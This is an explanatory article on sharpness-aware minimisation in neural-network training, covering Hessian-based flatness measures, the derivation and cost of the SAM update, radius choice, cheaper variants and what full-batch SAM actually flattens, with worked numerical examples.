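# Sharpness-aware minimisation, the Hessian trace and generalisation

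## Loss curvature, the Hessian trace and generalisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* as a method for training neural networks to perform better on data outside the training set. Ordinary training aims for a point where the loss is low, while SAM aims for one whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. It does this by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. SAM builds on the older idea that networks in flat regions of the loss generalise better than those in sharp regions. "Flat" has several meanings in this literature, and much of the confusion about SAM comes from mixing them up.

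### Training, batches and new data

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, its weights w. A loss function measures how far the output for each training example is from the right answer, and the training loss L(w) is the average of this loss over the training set. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, so gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction.

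Computing the full gradient needs a pass through all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids this by drawing a small random batch of examples at each step and using the average gradient on that batch:

w ← w − η · (average gradient over the batch)

where η is the learning rate. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 examples as the usual batch size. The batch gradient differs from the full one by a random error, the gradient noise, which tends to grow as the batch shrinks.

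The point of training is performance on new data. Test error is the share of wrong answers on examples that training never used, and the generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. (Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for something else, the drop in test accuracy on going from small batches to large ones.)

Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and then many different weight settings fit the training data perfectly. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) use the term "bad" interpolators for settings with zero training loss but a large loss on new data. In heavily over-parameterised networks, the minimisers typically form connected surfaces rather than separate valleys, according to Huang and Deng (2026) in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. They also cite a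 proof of connectedness for sufficiently over-parameterised deep networks with piecewise-linear activations. The training loss is the same everywhere on such a surface, so the point that training reaches depends on the starting weights, the optimiser, the batch size and the learning rate. This is why Foret and colleagues treat the choice of optimiser as a design decision about generalisation as well as speed.

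### The Hessian, its top eigenvalue and its trace

Move the weights from w by a small displacement δ. To second order, the loss becomes

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At a minimiser the gradient is zero and only the last term is left, so H alone determines how fast the loss rises nearby.

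The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A step of length r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λr². The top eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

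Suppose a model has two weights and a diagonal Hessian with entries 2 and 0.5, so the top eigenvalue is 2 and the trace is 2.5. A step of length 0.1 along the first weight raises the loss by 0.01, and the same step along the second raises it by 0.0025. If the direction is random, the average rise is 0.00625. In general, with d weights, the worst step of length r raises the loss by ½r² times the top eigenvalue, while a random step of that length raises it on average by ½r² times the trace divided by d.

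The top Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian trace can rank two minima in opposite orders. A minimum with Hessian diag(1.5, 1.5) has a lower top eigenvalue than one with Hessian diag(2, 0.5), but a higher trace (3 against 2.5). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) treats both quantities as typical measures of flatness, and later authors differ on which to use. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) lists papers that define a flat minimum by the smallest top eigenvalue and others that define it by the smallest trace, and shows that the two definitions can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same solutions. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) uses the trace. "Sharpness" loosely means how much the loss rises when the weights move a small distance, and the term can refer to either of these quantities or to a measured rise over a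 finite distance.

The difference matters in real networks because the eigenvalues are very uneven. Huang and Deng describe the usual pattern as a few large outliers and a broad bulk near zero. Keskar and colleagues likewise found that the loss around their sharp solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the dimensions. The top eigenvalue measures only the largest outlier, whereas the trace sums all the eigenvalues, so a million of 0.001 contribute as much to it as ten of 100. Away from a minimiser, some eigenvalues can be negative and cancel positive ones in the sum, so a small trace reliably indicates flatness only at or near a minimum.

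### A model with two weights

The smallest model with a whole curve of perfect fits has two weights, a and b, and the output f = ab. Let the target be 1 and the loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is never negative and is zero exactly when ab = 1, so every point on that curve is a minimiser, including (1, 1), (4, 0.25) and (10, 0.1). The curve also has a mirror-image branch where both weights are negative.

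Differentiating once gives the gradient, ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). Differentiating again gives the Hessian, with rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). On the curve ab = 1 the off-diagonal entries become 1, and the trace is

a² + b²

The determinant there is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, in which the loss does not change, and the other to the direction perpendicular to the curve.

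| a | b | Training loss | Hessian trace | Estimated rise in loss for a step of 0.1 across the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.010 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 16.06 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 100.01 | 0.500 |

All four rows fit the data perfectly, but the last has fifty times the curvature of the first. Since a² + b² is never less than 2ab, the trace on the curve is at least 2, and it equals 2 only where the weights are equal. Larger models behave similarly. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) proves that when the product of two matrices X and Y must equal a given matrix M, a minimiser is flat if XᵀX = YYᵀ. For 1×1 matrices, that condition is a² = b². *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) works out the flattest minima for products of more than two single weights.

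The trace a² + b² is also the squared length of the gradient of the output f = ab with respect to the weights, which is (b, a). This relationship extends beyond the example because, for a squared loss with the factor ½, the Hessian is the sum of one part built from the output's gradient and another multiplied by the remaining error, which is zero at a perfect fit. Vardhan and colleagues use the general form, in which the trace at a perfect fit equals the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the training examples. A low trace then means that small changes to the weights barely change the network's outputs on the training data.

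With very small steps, gradient descent on this model keeps a² − b² constant, because a² and b² change at the same rate, so the starting point determines which point on the curve training reaches. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1) with trace 2. One that starts at (2, 0.1) ends near (2.06, 0.49) with trace about 4.5. Plain gradient descent does not move the second run on towards (1, 1), because the gradient is zero everywhere on the curve. A method that lowers the trace has to move the weights along the curve when the fit is already perfect.

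In this model, the top eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian are equal at every minimiser, so the model cannot be used to tell which of them a method reduces. All its minimisers also give the same output, so a lower trace does not improve predictions on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* raises a general form of this second objection, that rescaling a network's weights can change its curvature without changing any of its predictions. In a large network, moving along the set of minimisers can also change the outputs on new inputs, and flatness can be related to test error only when this happens.

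### Where the flat-minima idea came from

The idea is older than deep learning. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for it from description length in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a forerunner of their better-known 1997 paper. Weights at a flat minimum can be stated less precisely than weights at a sharp one without ruining the fit, so they take fewer bits to write down. The minimum description length principle, which prefers the model with the shortest description, therefore favours flat minima as the simpler networks. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured flatness as the volume of the largest box around the weights inside which the training error stays tolerable, and their algorithm minimised the training error plus a penalty for a small box.

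In one test, they trained on 200 noisy points in a task where even the best possible classifier gets 9.27% wrong. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended with an error rate 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, while their method ended at most 0.25 points above it. But their method had also pruned the network to one working hidden unit, so the improvement could equally have come from using a smaller network.

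Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 while studying why large batches, which make it easier to spread training over many processors, often gave worse models. They trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 and once with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was high in both cases, but test accuracy was lower with large batches in all six networks, by 0.2 points on an easy digit task and by more than 5 on the hardest image task. They measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in the loss that a short search could find within a tiny box around the solution. This measure is related to the Hessian's top eigenvalue, not its trace. It was roughly ten to a hundred times higher after large-batch training, and in one network it was 925 with large batches and 9 with small ones. They argued that the noise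 in small-batch gradients moves the weights out of sharp regions, and that large batches have too little noise to do this.

The experiment changed the batch size, and both sharpness and test accuracy changed with it. Sharpness may have caused the change in accuracy, but the result is equally consistent with batch size affecting each separately. A side result from the same study fits the first explanation less well. With heavy data augmentation (training on shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images), one large-batch network matched its small-batch counterpart at about 90% test accuracy while its sharpness stayed at 469. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) addressed the same problem, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports the rival explanation that large-batch runs make too few weight updates, and that their generalisation deficit disappears once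 the number of updates is adapted.

A study of one training setting could not separate such explanations, so Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width). Three values for each setting gave 2,187 convolutional networks on the image set CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second image set brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained the networks to about the same training loss and tested how well each of 40 complexity measures ranked them by generalisation gap. They scored each measure by a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for a reversed order.

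Measures based on sharpness did best overall. A worst-case measure that scales each perturbation to the size of the weight scored 0.484. The version with random perturbations, which is more like the trace, scored 0.365. One well-known bound built from the norms of the layers scored −0.537, so it ranked the networks mostly backwards. None of these scores is for the Hessian trace itself. Jiang and colleagues called their controls for cause and effect a small step, and noted that they had tested only fairly small convolutional classifiers on two image sets.

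Averages over many settings can also hide consistent failures. The worst-case sharpness bound without the scaling scored 0.400 overall but −0.359 when only dropout changed. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found, for each one, at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Zhang and Louis (2025) showed in *Position* that small changes to training can shift many measures drastically while hardly affecting test error, though their main example is a norm of the weights rather than a curvature.

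Keskar and colleagues had already described, in an appendix, the objective of minimising the highest loss within a small ball around the weights, but they set it aside because each step would take too much computation. Foret and colleagues, who cite both the large-batch study and the comparison of 40 measures, found an approximation that needs only one extra gradient per step.

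## Computing a SAM update

Foret and colleagues began with a bound on the loss on new data. The bound contains the highest training loss within a given distance of the weights, and they made that quantity the training objective:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ε is a displacement of the weights, ‖ε‖ is its length, and ρ is the radius, the only setting SAM adds. The inner maximisation finds the displacement within the radius that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation searches for weights where even that worst-case loss is low. The objective equals the ordinary training loss L(w) plus the largest rise above it within the radius, so "sharpness" in this derivation means a worst-case rise over a finite distance. The objective contains neither the top eigenvalue of the Hessian nor its trace.

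SAM replaces the exact solution, which would be too slow, with two approximations.

### From the objective to the update

Close to w, the loss is roughly a straight slope:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w)

Only the dot product depends on ε. Among all vectors of length at most ρ, the one that points along the gradient makes it largest:

ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The uphill step is the gradient rescaled to length ρ. Foret and colleagues also derived the step for other ways of measuring length. If the limit applies to each weight separately, every weight moves by ρ in the direction of its gradient's sign. In their test on CIFAR-10, Euclidean length gave better accuracy, and random steps did worse than gradient-based ones.

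The other approximation concerns the outer minimum. The quantity to minimise is now L(w + ε̂), and ε̂ itself changes with w, so the chain rule gives a gradient with two terms:

∇L(w + ε̂) + (dε̂/dw)ᵀ ∇L(w + ε̂)

The second term contains the Hessian, because ε̂ comes from a gradient and its derivative therefore involves second derivatives. Software can compute the term without building the whole Hessian, but at extra cost. Foret and colleagues dropped it, which leaves the SAM update:

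w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε̂)

Dropping the term changes the update only when the one-step solution ε̂ is not the true worst displacement on the edge of the ball. At the worst displacement, the gradient at w + ε̂ is parallel to ε̂, which makes the term zero. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet (a convolutional image classifier) on CIFAR-10 with and without the term. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and differed more near convergence. Keeping the term made the test error worse. They called the reason "quite unclear", and one network trained on one dataset cannot settle the matter, but nearly everyone since has dropped the term.

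In practice one step of SAM goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
3. Compute ε̂ = ρ g / ‖g‖, taking the length over all the weights together.
4. Move the weights to w + ε̂ and compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss there.
5. Restore the original weights w.
6. Give g′ to the base optimiser in place of g. With plain SGD, this means w ← w − η g′.

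The base optimiser can also be SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) or Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Using the same batch in step 4 matters because SAM can do worse than its base optimiser if the two gradients come from different batches, as Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) report in *SAMPa*. Foret and colleagues split large batches across several chips and compute a separate uphill step on each, which changes what SAM flattens.

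### One update by hand

Take a loss with one steep and one shallow direction:

L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²)

The curvature is 10 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. At w = (0.1, 1) the gradient is (10 × 0.1, 1) = (1, 1), so plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount.

The gradient has length √2 ≈ 1.414. With ρ = 0.05, the uphill step is 0.05/1.414 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.035, 0.035), which leads to the point (0.135, 1.035). The gradient there is about (1.354, 1.035), which exceeds the original gradient by 0.354 in the steep direction and 0.035 in the shallow one, a ratio of ten to one. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent would move to (0.0900, 0.9900), while SAM moves to about (0.0865, 0.9896).

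The general rule follows from expanding the gradient around w:

∇L(w + ε̂) ≈ ∇L(w) + ρ H∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The Hessian multiplies each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so the extra push is largest where the loss is steepest. In this example the curvature is the same at every point, so it affects SAM's update but the update cannot lower it. SAM can lower the curvature only if it varies from point to point, as it does in a neural network's loss.

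Both approximations are good here. The uphill step raises the loss by 0.0776, and the worst displacement of length 0.05 would raise it by 0.0785. The dropped term is about (0.056, −0.006), much smaller than the gradient that SAM keeps.

### The unnormalised variant

Many theoretical papers study a simpler update, in which the uphill step is ρ times the gradient:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρ∇L(w))

Some analyses of SAM leave out the division by the gradient's length, so the uphill step has length ρ‖∇L(w)‖ instead of ρ. This step shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimiser, whereas ordinary SAM's step has length ρ however small the gradient is. In the worked example, the unnormalised step is 0.071 long instead of 0.05, and the gradient at its end is (1.5, 1.05). *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) calls this variant "un-normalized SAM", lists five analyses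 that use it, and questions whether theorists may leave out the division for convenience.

The attraction for theorists is a clean formula. To first order in ρ, the new gradient is ∇L(w) + ρH∇L(w), which is the gradient of

L(w) + (ρ/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

So the unnormalised variant approximately minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The same expansion for ordinary SAM gives the penalty ρ‖∇L(w)‖, without the square. This penalty has a kink where the gradient is zero, and the formula for ε̂ divides by zero there. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero.

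*Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) covers both versions with one formula, which divides the gradient by its length raised to a power α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary SAM and α = 0 gives the unnormalised variant. If the curvature never exceeds K and the learning rate is at most 1/K, the proof guarantees that a full-batch step lowers the loss as long as the gradient is longer than (Kρ)^(1/α). For ordinary SAM this threshold is Kρ, which is 0.5 in the worked example. If Kρ is below 1, the threshold falls as α falls and disappears for the unnormalised variant. SAM may still make progress below the threshold, but the proof does not guarantee it. A theorem about the unnormalised variant near a minimiser therefore need not hold for SAM as people run it.

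### Choosing the radius

The radius is the length of the whole displacement, so each weight moves very little. In a network with 25 million weights, a step of length 0.05 changes a typical weight by about 0.00001.

Foret and colleagues tried ρ values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and compared them on a held-out tenth of the training set. They recommend 0.05 as a default. The values they selected for images ranged from 0.01 on photographs of house numbers to 0.2 for one network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The default was only slightly less accurate than a tuned value. When they fine-tuned a large pretrained network to recognise aircraft, the test error was 8.15% without SAM, 7.06% with ρ = 0.05 and 6.80% with a tuned ρ. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) likewise reports that the best value often lies between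 0.02 and 0.2. Language tasks can require smaller values. Xie and colleagues used 0.05 for most of the text tasks on which they fine-tuned the language model BERT, but 0.01 for one and 0.005 for two others.

An experiment with wrong labels shows most clearly what a badly chosen radius does. Foret and colleagues replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, trained a network with SAM, and then trained a second one from scratch on the labels that the first had predicted. The table gives the second network's error on correctly labelled validation images. (The original caption calls the numbers accuracies, but they rise with the amount of noise and match the error rates elsewhere in the paper.)

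| Wrong labels | ρ = 0 (no SAM) | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 13.7% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 40% | 31.2% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 25.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 40.9% |
| 60% | 52.3% | 50.1% | 48.9% | 47.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% | 80.1% |
| 80% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 21.0% | 56.1% | 77.1% | 89.9% |

When the radius is too small, SAM behaves like its base optimiser and the network fits the wrong labels. A radius that is too large stops the network from learning, and the 89.9% error in the bottom corner is what guessing among ten classes would give. The useful range can be narrow. At 60% wrong labels, raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the error from 47.1% to 8.7%, but raising it to 0.2 brings the error back up to 23.3%. *Learning from Loss Landscape* (2025), which applies SAM to networks that run at reduced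 numerical precision, also describes a sharp fall in generalisation when ρ is too large and fitting of noise when it is too small. The radius is therefore probably too small if the training and validation curves of a SAM run are indistinguishable from those of SGD, and probably too large if the run cannot fit the training set.

A radius chosen for one version of SAM does not carry over to another. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, used 0.05 for ordinary SAM, 0.1 for the unnormalised variant and 2.0 for ASAM, which adapts the uphill step to the scale of the weights.

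Some recent work varies the radius ρ during training. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) argues that the same ρ can be too small to escape a very sharp region and needlessly large in a flat one, and adjusts it at each step to changes in the local sharpness. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) fixes the rise in loss that the perturbation causes. To first order this rise is ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so the radius is the chosen rise divided by the gradient norm. The radius therefore grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero, and needs a cap.

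### Using SAM only at the end of training

Each SAM update needs two gradients, and the second cannot be computed until the first is finished, so each step takes about twice as long as with the base optimiser. To keep their comparisons fair, Foret and colleagues allowed the runs without SAM twice as many epochs (passes through the training data).

The simplest way to reduce SAM's computation is to use it for only a small part of the run. Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD, switched to SAM at some epoch, and kept the total number of epochs fixed. Runs with different switching points shared the same starting weights and batch order, so they were identical until one of them switched. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM at the end of a 200-epoch run gave about the same test error as SAM throughout. Using SAM for five of the 200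 epochs adds 2.5% to the number of gradients computed, whereas using it throughout adds 100%. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian, their measure of sharpness, fell just as quickly after the switch, but they did not report the trace.

In the reverse order, networks trained with SAM for the first 80% of the run and SGD for the rest were still clearly worse than those trained with SAM to the end. Varying the radius in the early phase from 0.02 to 0.2 made no significant difference to the final test error. In a small full-batch experiment, the top eigenvalue rose sharply again soon after the switch to plain gradient descent, however late the switch came.

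Their explanation has two stages. SAM first leaves the minimum that SGD had found, at an exponential rate, and then settles at a flatter point in the same valley. The argument rests on which minima an optimiser can stay at. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian at a minimum, B the batch size, and γ a constant for how strongly the gradient noise lines up with the steep directions. The minimum can hold each method only if

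- SGD: S ≤ B/(η²γ)
- SAM: S · (1 + ρ²γS/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

The extra factor is greater than 1, so SAM's condition is stricter. In earlier experiments, SGD tended to end close to its own limit, where SAM's condition is violated. As predicted by the theory, the training loss jumped after the switch from SGD to SAM and then fell.

The theory uses the unnormalised update, a squared loss and separate batches for the two gradients. Xie and colleagues found separate batches harmful in practice, so the proof describes a somewhat different method from the ordinary SAM used in the experiments. However, the pattern held when Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiments with the unnormalised variant. They also removed the last learning-rate cut from their schedules, because the learning rate itself affects sharpness. If the learning rate ends near zero, a few final epochs may not move the weights far enough,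 so switching to SAM earlier would be safer.

Two 2026 studies of language models switch to SAM when the learning rate starts to fall. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained a model with 60 million weights and used SAM for the last 10% of the run. This added about 10% to the computation, and the model kept more of its performance after fine-tuning and after its weights were stored at lower precision. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) used SAM for the last sixth of training, which added about 17% to the computation.

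### Cheaper uphill steps

Other methods keep SAM on for the whole run and make the uphill step cheaper. Xie and colleagues rearranged the update so that two processors can compute the two gradients at the same time. Their method, SAMPa, keeps a second set of weights y, a forecast of where the main weights are heading:

- uphill point: w̃ = w + ρ ∇L(y) / ‖∇L(y)‖
- next forecast: y ← w − η ∇L(y)
- next weights: w ← w − η ∇L(w̃)

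All three lines use the old w and y on the right-hand side. The gradient at y is already known from the previous step, so the gradients at w̃ and at the new forecast no longer depend on each other. The gradient at the forecast uses the next mini-batch, so each uphill step still shares its batch with the downhill step that follows. The final version also mixes a fifth of the gradient at the forecast into the update.

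Over five networks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 95.81% for SAM, 95.86% for the basic form of SAMPa and 95.99% for the mixed form. Communication between the processors took 7.5% of the running time, so the real speedup was a little under twofold. SAMPa does not reduce computation, and it needs two graphics processors with equal memory. A simpler method reuses the last gradient from the perturbed point as the new uphill direction. It needs only one gradient per step, but it did worse than plain SGD.

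Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, do get by with one gradient per step. They keep a running average w̄ of the weights, made of 99% of the old average and 1% of the new weights at each step, and compute the gradient at

w̄ + ρ (w − w̄) / ‖w − w̄‖

They apply this gradient to w and use w̄ as the final model. The direction of the step is chosen without using the loss, so the step may not increase it. The step also starts from the average, w̄, instead of the current weights, w. If w is further than ρ from w̄, the gradient comes from a point between the two, and if w is closer, it comes from a point beyond w. This explains why their radius, 2.0, is so much larger than SAM's.

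On CIFAR-100 with the image network ResNet-50, EMASAM reached 82.34% accuracy and SAM 79.41%. But averaging the weights without any uphill step gave 81.50%, so most of the gain over SAM came from the averaging. EMASAM's radius of 2.0 was also the best of nine values tried on that task, while SAM used its default of 0.05. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, EMASAM reached 82.96%, below SAM's 84.05%.

Several other shortcuts exist:

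- Momentum-SAM, as *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* describes it, steps along the optimiser's momentum and so costs no extra gradient. In Ratchatorn and Tanaka's tests it scored below SAM on average with all four networks they tried on small images.
- ESAM perturbs only some of the weights and uses only some of the examples. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* credits it with roughly halving SAM's cost, but Xie and colleagues saw no time saving when they included the selection of examples.
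- Deng and Pang (2025), in *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization*, split SAM's gradient into the ordinary gradient and a curvature-related remainder, and reuse the remainder over several steps. They report a speedup of about 40% on CIFAR at similar accuracy.
- *ZO-SAM* (2026) replaces one of the two gradients with an estimate made from loss values alone.

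### A closer approximation to the worst case

The obvious way to follow the objective more closely is to take several small uphill steps instead of one. Foret and colleagues tried up to five. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, the maximum loss found with five steps was about 3% higher than with one, but the test error was 2.77% either way. On CIFAR-100, taking several steps reduced the error slightly, from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Chen and Zhou (2026) found in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly with four steps, from 80.93% to 80.65%.

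Chen and Zhou attribute this to a mismatch in the update, which takes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. They argue that the update works because the gradient at the perturbed point, when applied at w, points more nearly towards the worst point in the neighbourhood than the gradient at w does. This holds in the worked example, where the gradient at w points at 45° from the w₁ axis, the gradient at the perturbed point at 37.4°, and the true worst displacement at 36.3°. After several uphill steps, the path may have curved, and the last gradient can be a less accurate estimate of the worst direction from w.

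XSAM keeps SAM's uphill step but changes the direction of descent. In the plane that contains the uphill step and the gradient at its end, it measures the loss at 20 to 40 points on an arc at a fixed distance from w, and picks the direction with the highest loss. The weights then move directly away from that direction, by the same distance as in a SAM update. XSAM still computes both of SAM's gradients, but because the best angle changes slowly, it searches only once per epoch and adds almost nothing to the training time. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 with SAM.

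XSAM raised accuracy from 80.93% to 81.24% in that setting, and from 77.04% to 77.22% with ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The gains are consistent but small, and XSAM has an extra distance to tune. Together with the results for the dropped term and repeated uphill steps, these gains suggest that a poor approximation of the worst case is not the main limit on SAM's accuracy.

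## What SAM flattens when it uses the whole training set

Full-batch SAM computes both of its gradients from all the training data, so its updates contain no gradient noise. People rarely train large networks this way, and test accuracy tends to improve as the batch used for the uphill step gets smaller. But without noise, the method is simple enough to analyse exactly. The main result is that full-batch SAM lowers the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, even though minimising the formula it approximates would lower a different quantity.

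### Three definitions of sharpness

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, separated three definitions of sharpness that appear in the case for SAM. Each measures the rise in loss at distance ρ from the weights, and they differ in the direction of the displacement:

- **Worst direction:** the largest rise within the radius. SAM's stated objective contains this one.
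- **Gradient direction:** the rise after a step of length ρ along the gradient. SAM's one-step approximation of the objective contains this one.
- **Average direction:** the mean rise over random directions. Foret and colleagues' guarantee about new data rests on this one.

Far from a minimiser, the gradient term dominates the expansion of the loss. The worst-direction and gradient-direction definitions of sharpness then both give about ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so replacing one with the other looks harmless. At a minimiser only the curvature term remains, which is ½ρ²vᵀHv for a step of length ρ along a unit vector v. Worst-direction sharpness therefore depends on the top eigenvalue of H, and average-direction sharpness on its trace.

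The gradient direction is undefined at a minimiser, where the gradient is zero. Very close to a minimiser, the gradient is approximately H times the displacement from it, so it has no component in directions where the loss is flat. The value of vᵀHv then lies between the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and the largest, depending on the direction from which the weights approach. An optimiser that actually minimised ½ρ²vᵀHv would approach from the direction where it is lowest, giving ½ρ² times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

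With ρ = 0.1, the two minima compared earlier, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(1.5, 1.5), come out as follows:

| Definition | A penalty favours a small | Rise at diag(2, 0.5) | Rise at diag(1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst direction | top eigenvalue | 0.01 | 0.0075 |
| Gradient direction (lowest value) | lowest non-zero eigenvalue | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Average direction | trace | 0.00625 | 0.0075 |

A penalty on the worst direction is smaller for diag(1.5, 1.5) than for diag(2, 0.5), while the other two penalties are smaller for diag(2, 0.5). These differences are all of order ρ². Wen and colleagues proved that a penalty selects among minimisers only if the optimiser gets within about ρ² of the lowest possible penalised loss. With a larger error, the optimiser could stop at any perfect fit.

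They also built a loss with four weights on which the three preferences lead to different places:

L = F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², with F₁ = x₁² + 6x₂² + 8 and F₂ = 4(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + 1

Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 is a minimiser, and the two non-zero eigenvalues there are 2F₁ and 2F₂. Moving x₁ and x₂ changes the curvature but leaves the loss at zero. In their simulations, three methods quickly reached zero loss and then crept along the set of minimisers to three different points:

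| Method | Final (x₁, x₂) | F₁ | F₂ | F₁ + F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch SAM | (0, 0) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Gradient descent on the gradient-direction loss | (1, 1) | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Single-example SAM | (0.8, 0.14) | 8.76 | 1.89 | 10.66 |

Full-batch SAM found the smallest top eigenvalue, and single-example SAM found the smallest trace. The methods in the top two rows differ only in the Hessian term that SAM drops from its gradient, so that term matters greatly near a minimiser. Foret and colleagues found that keeping the term made their test error worse, but they could not explain why. In the example, the exact gradient pulls towards a small lowest eigenvalue and lets the top one grow. This may explain their result, although their experiment used mini-batches and the example does not.

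### The full-batch theorem

Wen and colleagues proved that this behaviour is general, under certain conditions. Full-batch SAM first follows nearly the same path as gradient descent, and comes within a distance of order ηρ of the set of minimisers after about ln(1/ρ)/η steps. It then moves along the set in the direction that lowers the top eigenvalue fastest, which takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a radius ρ of 0.01, these formulas give about 46 steps and 100,000 steps, up to constants that depend on the problem.

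The proof assumes that

- the loss has four continuous derivatives, and its minimisers form a smooth surface with the loss curving upwards in every direction off it;
- the top eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next one everywhere on that surface, since otherwise the top eigenvector is not unique;
- ρ/η and η ln(1/ρ) are both small enough, so the radius is far smaller than the learning rate but not exponentially small.

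Ordinary training breaks some of these conditions. Networks with ReLU activations have kinks in their loss. A learning rate of 0.1 with the default radius of 0.05 gives ρ/η = 0.5, and the ratio grows as the schedule lowers the learning rate. Even where the conditions hold, SAM may stop at a point on the surface where the top eigenvalue is only at a local minimum.

### How the weights drift along the set of minimisers

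Let u be the gradient divided by its length, so the uphill step is ρu. Expanding the gradient at the perturbed point one order further than before gives

∇L(w + ρu) ≈ ∇L(w) + ρHu + ½ρ² ∇(uᵀHu)

where the last gradient treats u as fixed. The last term contains third derivatives of the loss, because it measures how the curvature along u changes as the weights move.

Near the set of minimisers, ∇L(w) only pulls the weights back towards the set. The term ρHu also points across the valley, since the Hessian has no curvature along the set. Only the third-derivative term can carry the weights along it. If u is the top eigenvector, uᵀHu is the top eigenvalue λ₁, and each update moves the weights along the set by about

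−½ηρ² ∇λ₁

SAM therefore lowers the top eigenvalue using two ordinary gradients per step. The sign of u doesn't matter because u appears twice in the term.

The model with two weights, where the minimisers lie on the curve ab = 1, shows the drift. In *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, Si and Yun (2023) ran three methods on a doubled version of this model's loss. Gradient descent and the unnormalised variant of SAM stopped close to where they first met the curve. Ordinary SAM continued along the curve towards (1, 1), the flattest point. The unnormalised variant stops because its uphill step shrinks with the gradient, and the drift shrinks with the square of that step.

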